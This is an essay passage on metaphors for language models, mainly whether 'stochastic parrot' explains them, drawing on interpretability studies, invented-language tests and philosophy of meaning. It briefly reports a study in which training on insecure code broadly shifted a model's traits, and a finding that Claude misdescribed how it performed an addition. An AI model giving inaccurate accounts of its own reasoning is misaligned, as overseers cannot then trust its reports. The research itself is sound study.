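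The simulator view predicts that a chatbot can change the secret object when asked twice, or behave worse under another name, which someone who thinks of it as a single agent with settled beliefs has no reason to expect. But researchers can say "it was playing a different character" after any behaviour, which is the fault Hempel found in comparing minds to islands joined beneath the sea. To avoid this, they have to say beforehand which character a prompt or a set of training examples makes more likely, as the security-class control allowed Betley's team to do.

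The simulator metaphor has been made most precise for pretrained models, where it can mean that a program draws each token from learned probabilities and adds it to the text. Nobody has an equally clear statement of what it means for models after reinforcement learning. There is also no agreed test for whether two pieces of text come from the same character.

It is also uncertain whether "character" refers to a causal kind. If a model's characters are clusters of traits in Boyd's sense, as cats are, changing one trait should tend to change the others. Training models on insecure code did change many traits at once. But Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed only a few, so the Assistant's traits may be less closely linked than those of the villains that models learned from fiction.

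## Is "stochastic parrot" an explanation of how language models work?

When a chatbot seems kind, some of the kindness may come from the reader, who is used to finding a person behind any fluent text. In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientists Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, and their colleague Angelina McMillan-Major made this point by calling language models "stochastic parrots" in their paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. Most of the paper is about the costs and harms of building ever larger models. The phrase appears where they discuss what happens when people mistake a model's output for somebody's words.

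### What the phrase claimed

Bender, Gebru and colleagues treat a language as a pairing of forms, which are strings of letters or sounds, with the meanings people use them to convey. Models train only on forms, so they argue that models have no access to meaning. They also argue that models have no communicative intent. People who talk to each other share some common ground, keep track of each other's thoughts and want to get something across. Bender and colleagues think a model does none of this, so readers supply any coherence they find in its text. They define a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, according to how likely they are to combine, "without any reference to meaning".

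A very small program fits this definition exactly. Suppose it has processed two sentences, "The dog bit the man" and "The man fed the dog", and records only which word follows which. After "the", the words "dog" and "man" are equally likely. After "man", the sentence is equally likely to end or to continue with "fed". Starting from "the", the program writes "The man fed the man" if it picks "man", continues with "fed", picks "man" again and stops. The probability of this is

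½ × ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/16

Neither of the original sentences says this, and nothing in the program records who fed whom.

In Black's terms, the metaphor's implicative complex includes at least these statements:

- A model repeats words that it has met.
- It recombines them by chance.
- It does not understand them.
- It is not trying to tell anyone anything.
- Anyone who treats it as a speaker is making a mistake.

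Bender later revised the list. In an interview published as *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), she said the verb "to parrot" was a better source for the metaphor than the bird, because real parrots undoubtedly have some kind of inner life. When an interviewer objected that models produce new sentences, she replied that "stochastic" already allows for this, since it means parroting things back "but not verbatim".

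### Three claims under one name

People now use the phrase to make at least three different claims. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025), for example, takes it to mean that models imitate language without understanding or reasoning, although the original definition does not mention reasoning.

| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Models lack meaning | A good theory of meaning whose conditions a model meets |
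| Their behaviour follows from surface word statistics | Correct answers that those statistics make unlikely, or internal states that stand for something more abstract than words and affect the output |
| They cannot solve new problems | A solution to a problem that nobody had solved |

A system can produce something new without understanding it. For example, a pocket calculator can multiply two numbers that nobody has multiplied before, yet few people would say that it understands them.

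### Invented languages

A language model cannot just look up what usually comes next. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible five-token sequences, and a collection of ten trillion tokens contains at most one in 30 billion of them. Most of the missing sequences are gibberish, but many are sensible, so a model has to generalize. The dispute is about how abstract the patterns it learns are.

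Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, tested what they call the strong version of the hypothesis, that models rely on patterns close to the surface, such as which tokens tend to occur near each other. They described invented languages to the models in plain English and gave no examples of correct output. The rules called for text that ordinary statistics make very unlikely. They collected 50 outputs per rule from each of five setups: GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama, Qwen with written reasoning, and Qwen without it.

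In one set of tasks, a model wrote a story of about 20 sentences. The researchers used three versions of the prompt. In the first, they asked for an ordinary English story. In the second, they made the same request but added a list of letter pairs that are rare in English. In the third, they presented those pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it. For each version, the table gives the median share of a story's letter pairs that came from the list, after the researchers removed extra text such as commentary.

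| Model | Ordinary story | Ordinary story, list in the prompt | Story in the new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 57% |
| Qwen, with written reasoning | 0% | 2.1% | 63% |
| OLMo | 0% | 0.6% | 71% |

If models only repeated their input, the last two columns would be similar. In another task, the models had to add an irrelevant second verb to every verb and mark it with the ending -qw. When the instructions stressed that the two verbs should be unrelated in meaning, all the models chose verbs that were less alike, although verbs that occur together in ordinary text are usually related.

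The hardest tasks were translations between two invented languages. In one task, the endings -qw, -jx and -kz mark the past, present and future in the first language, but the future, past and present in the second. A model that copies -qw therefore turns a past event into a future one. All the models came closer to the right answers than random strings did, and Qwen with written reasoning sometimes matched them exactly. In a harder version, where the correct answer shares no characters with the prompt, Qwen with written reasoning had a median score of 0.65 (1 is a perfect match), GPT-4o had 0.06, and OLMo and Llama had 0.

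This is good evidence against the strong hypothesis. The researchers also searched eight large collections of training text for 19 strings from their prompts and answers, and found only one, in unrelated passages. But they tested only what the models wrote, and they do not claim to have shown humanlike understanding. The steep drop on the last task suggests that familiar word forms constrain models a good deal. Llama, the only one of the five with no further training after learning to predict text, had the weakest results. In the story task, its use of the rare pairs in the new language was not reliably higher than when they were merely in the prompt. The 2021 paper was about models of this kind, so the study is weaker evidence against the phrase as that paper used it than as people apply it to chatbots.

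A defender could say that abstract patterns are still statistical patterns. Zimmerman and colleagues agree, and point out that everything a model does is pattern matching if the term is defined broadly enough. But no result could count against a claim that broad, which is the fault Hempel found in pseudo-explanations.

### What happens inside a model

Researchers can also look for abstract patterns directly. In a 2025 study published on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Many of the same internal features were active each time, although "small" and "petit" have no letters in common. When the researchers replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot" taken from an English prompt, the model gave the opposite of "hot" in whichever language it was using. The model was therefore using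 a pattern that does not depend on the surface form of any one language.

They also studied how the model adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated that the sum was near 92, while another worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5, and together these gave 95. The feature for the last digit was also active on a table of astronomical measurements, where an observation that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes would end at minute 45. So the network had learned something more general than the text of sums. Yet when the researchers asked the model how it had found 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1, so "parrot" is a fair description of its explanation but not of its calculation.

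In the same study's rabbit rhyme, the model represented the rhyming word before it began the line. The researchers tested this further by inserting the feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the end of the first line in 25 poems. In 70 per cent of cases, the model wrote a second line that ended with the inserted word. With "green" inserted after "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." The model was choosing earlier words to suit a later one, which an account based on likely neighbours does not explain. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

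Not every language model seems to plan its rhymes ahead. *Where's the Plan?* describes an experiment that replaced a model's internal state at the line break with its state from a poem with another rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the second line then took on the other rhyme up to 63 per cent of the time. In the largest Qwen and Llama models tested, the replacement had almost no effect, even though a probe could read information about the rhyme there. These models kept relying on the last word of the first line, so they may only look back for a rhyme when they need one.

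### A problem nobody had solved

The third claim is false. *The Exponential Time Refutation*, by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, recounts how an AI system built by OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about a logic problem called 3-SAT, in October 2026. A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions, each of which requires at least one of three statements to be true, and the task is to determine whether all the conditions can hold at once. If the statements concern n basic yes-or-no facts, there are 2ⁿ combinations to check, which for n = 50 is about a million billion. According to the hypothesis, every method needs a number of steps that grows like 2^(cn), for some fixed c greater than 0. The system found a method whose exponent is a smaller and smaller fraction of n as n grows.

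Fortnow adds that the proof-checking program Lean verified the proof, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation the same month, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, after one of its Claude models found the core method. Repetition could hardly have produced this result, because computer scientists had spent years proving theorems on the assumption that the hypothesis was true. Even if the system recombined known techniques, mathematicians do that too.

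Mitchell has since narrowed the claim. According to *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, she wrote in 2026 that AI systems, as distinct from language models, are not stochastic parrots. The distinction is sensible, since systems that prove theorems add further training, tools and automatic checks to a model that predicts text. It also means the phrase does not apply to most of the products people now use it to criticise.

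### Does performance settle what models mean?

Defenders of the phrase can keep the first claim and give up the second and third. On this view, the paper was about meaning, and no amount of good performance shows that a model means anything by its words. According to *Stop saying LLM* (2025), the dominant critical framework for evaluating models is the idea that they handle linguistic form without access to meaning.

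The 2021 paper treated performance on tests as evidence about understanding. Bender, Gebru and colleagues wrote that no actual understanding was taking place in models such as BERT, an early language model from Google, and cited tests from which researchers had removed misleading cues. In a 2019 experiment of this kind, Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao had BERT choose the premise that makes an argument work. At best it was right 77 per cent of the time, close to the score of untrained people, but it was relying on cues such as the word "not". When they changed the test so that the cues no longer helped, it did no better than chance. If failing such tests was evidence that BERT did not understand, passing them must be some evidence that a later model does, though weaker evidence, because the later model may have found a shortcut that nobody has noticed.

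They also wrote that a model's text is not grounded in "any model of the world", a claim researchers can investigate. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found that the internal activity of Llama-2 models has a structure that matches places and times. But it warns that a match alone is not a representation. For example, a tree's rings match the years of its life, but the tree does not use them to tell its age. Anthropic's experiments go further, because changing the features for "small" changed what the model wrote. This shows that the model uses these features, though they could be about size or only about how people write about size.

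The answer depends on which theory of meaning one accepts. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* points out that the parrot argument works only if meaning consists in a connection between words and things outside the speaker, or in what speakers intend. Distributional semantics instead holds that a word's meaning depends on its relations to other words, which are what models learn from text. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill apply conceptual role semantics to language models. On that theory, a concept's meaning is the part it plays in thought, so someone grasps "small" partly by knowing that it is the opposite of "large" and that an ant is smaller than a dog. Claude 3.5 Haiku probably meets at least some of these conditions.

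Even a theory that requires a connection with the world does not clearly rule out that models can refer to things. On Boyd's account of reference, people who cannot test for an acid can still refer to acids by relying on chemists. A model's words also come from people who had dealings with acids. Bender could answer that a person who borrows the word intends to use it as the chemists do, whereas a model intends nothing. The disagreement then depends on whether models have communicative intent. In 2021 she argued that they do not, partly because their training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. This no longer holds for chatbots, whose further training depends on how people judge their answers. The change removes one reason for being sure that chatbots have no intentions, though it does not show that they have any.

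### Reasoning models and the risk of underestimating them

Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, think the "stochastic parrot" metaphor suited models that only predicted text, but that it has reached its limits with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, test them and correct their mistakes. They cite a proof by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal that transformers, the kind of network behind nearly all language models, can solve more problems when they write down intermediate steps than when they answer at once. A network's fixed number of layers limits how much it can compute before it produces a token, but unlike a parrot, it can build on what it has already written.

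In their view, imitating reasoning well enough is a way of reasoning, though a brittle one. This is plausible for some tasks. A program that correctly imitates someone adding two numbers has added them, whereas a simulated storm produces no rain. Some critics of AI have also moved away from the parrot metaphor. *On Flocks*, in the newsletter Cybernetic Forests, instead uses the term "stochastic flocks" for systems of several cooperating agents.

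Kempt and Lavie also argue that the metaphor is dangerous. People who think of models as parrots may underestimate what the models can do, expose themselves to more risk and see less need to regulate them. This seems likely, since people wouldn't expect a parrot to find flaws in software or carry out a fraud. But Kempt and Lavie offer no evidence that the metaphor has had this effect, and the metaphor could also protect people. Someone who has heard that a chatbot is a parrot may be less inclined to take its legal advice or fall in love with it. Mitchell now defends the phrase partly by arguing that it discourages people from humanizing AI.

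### A theory or a warning?

Of the five questions for assessing a metaphor, "stochastic parrot" does best on the one about redescription. When a chatbot invents a book title, people tend to say that it made a mistake or lied. The metaphor redescribes the invented title as text that resembles real titles and comes from the same process that produces correct ones, which explains why it looks convincing.

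The metaphor does worse on prediction. If it is a claim about word statistics, it correctly predicts that models do badly when an answer looks unlike anything in their training data, as most did on the hardest translation task. But it also predicts that models will fail at tasks where some of them succeed. If it is a claim about meaning alone, it predicts nothing. Its users have seldom explicated it, and the precise version that Zimmerman and colleagues worked out is false of several models. The phrase does pick out a causal kind, programs that choose each word by its recorded neighbours. The two-sentence program belongs to this kind, but today's chatbots do not.

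"Stochastic parrot" is not a theory-constitutive metaphor in Boyd's sense, because Bender, Gebru and colleagues stated the idea literally in the same sentence, just before the words "a stochastic parrot". Bender said in the 2024 interview that the phrase was meant to "make vivid" a point about form without meaning, so it belongs with Boyd's teaching metaphors, such as the electron cloud. Some readers took it for a full account of how models work, which it was not meant to be.

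The phrase "stochastic parrot" was also part of a warning that people would trust fluent text for which nobody is accountable. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" gives the example of a Palestinian man who posted "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook. Translation software turned this into "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him. The warning does not depend on the paper's claim that language models produce text without reference to meaning. Software that understood Arabic fairly well could have made the same mistake, and the police would still have needed to ask someone who could answer for the translation.
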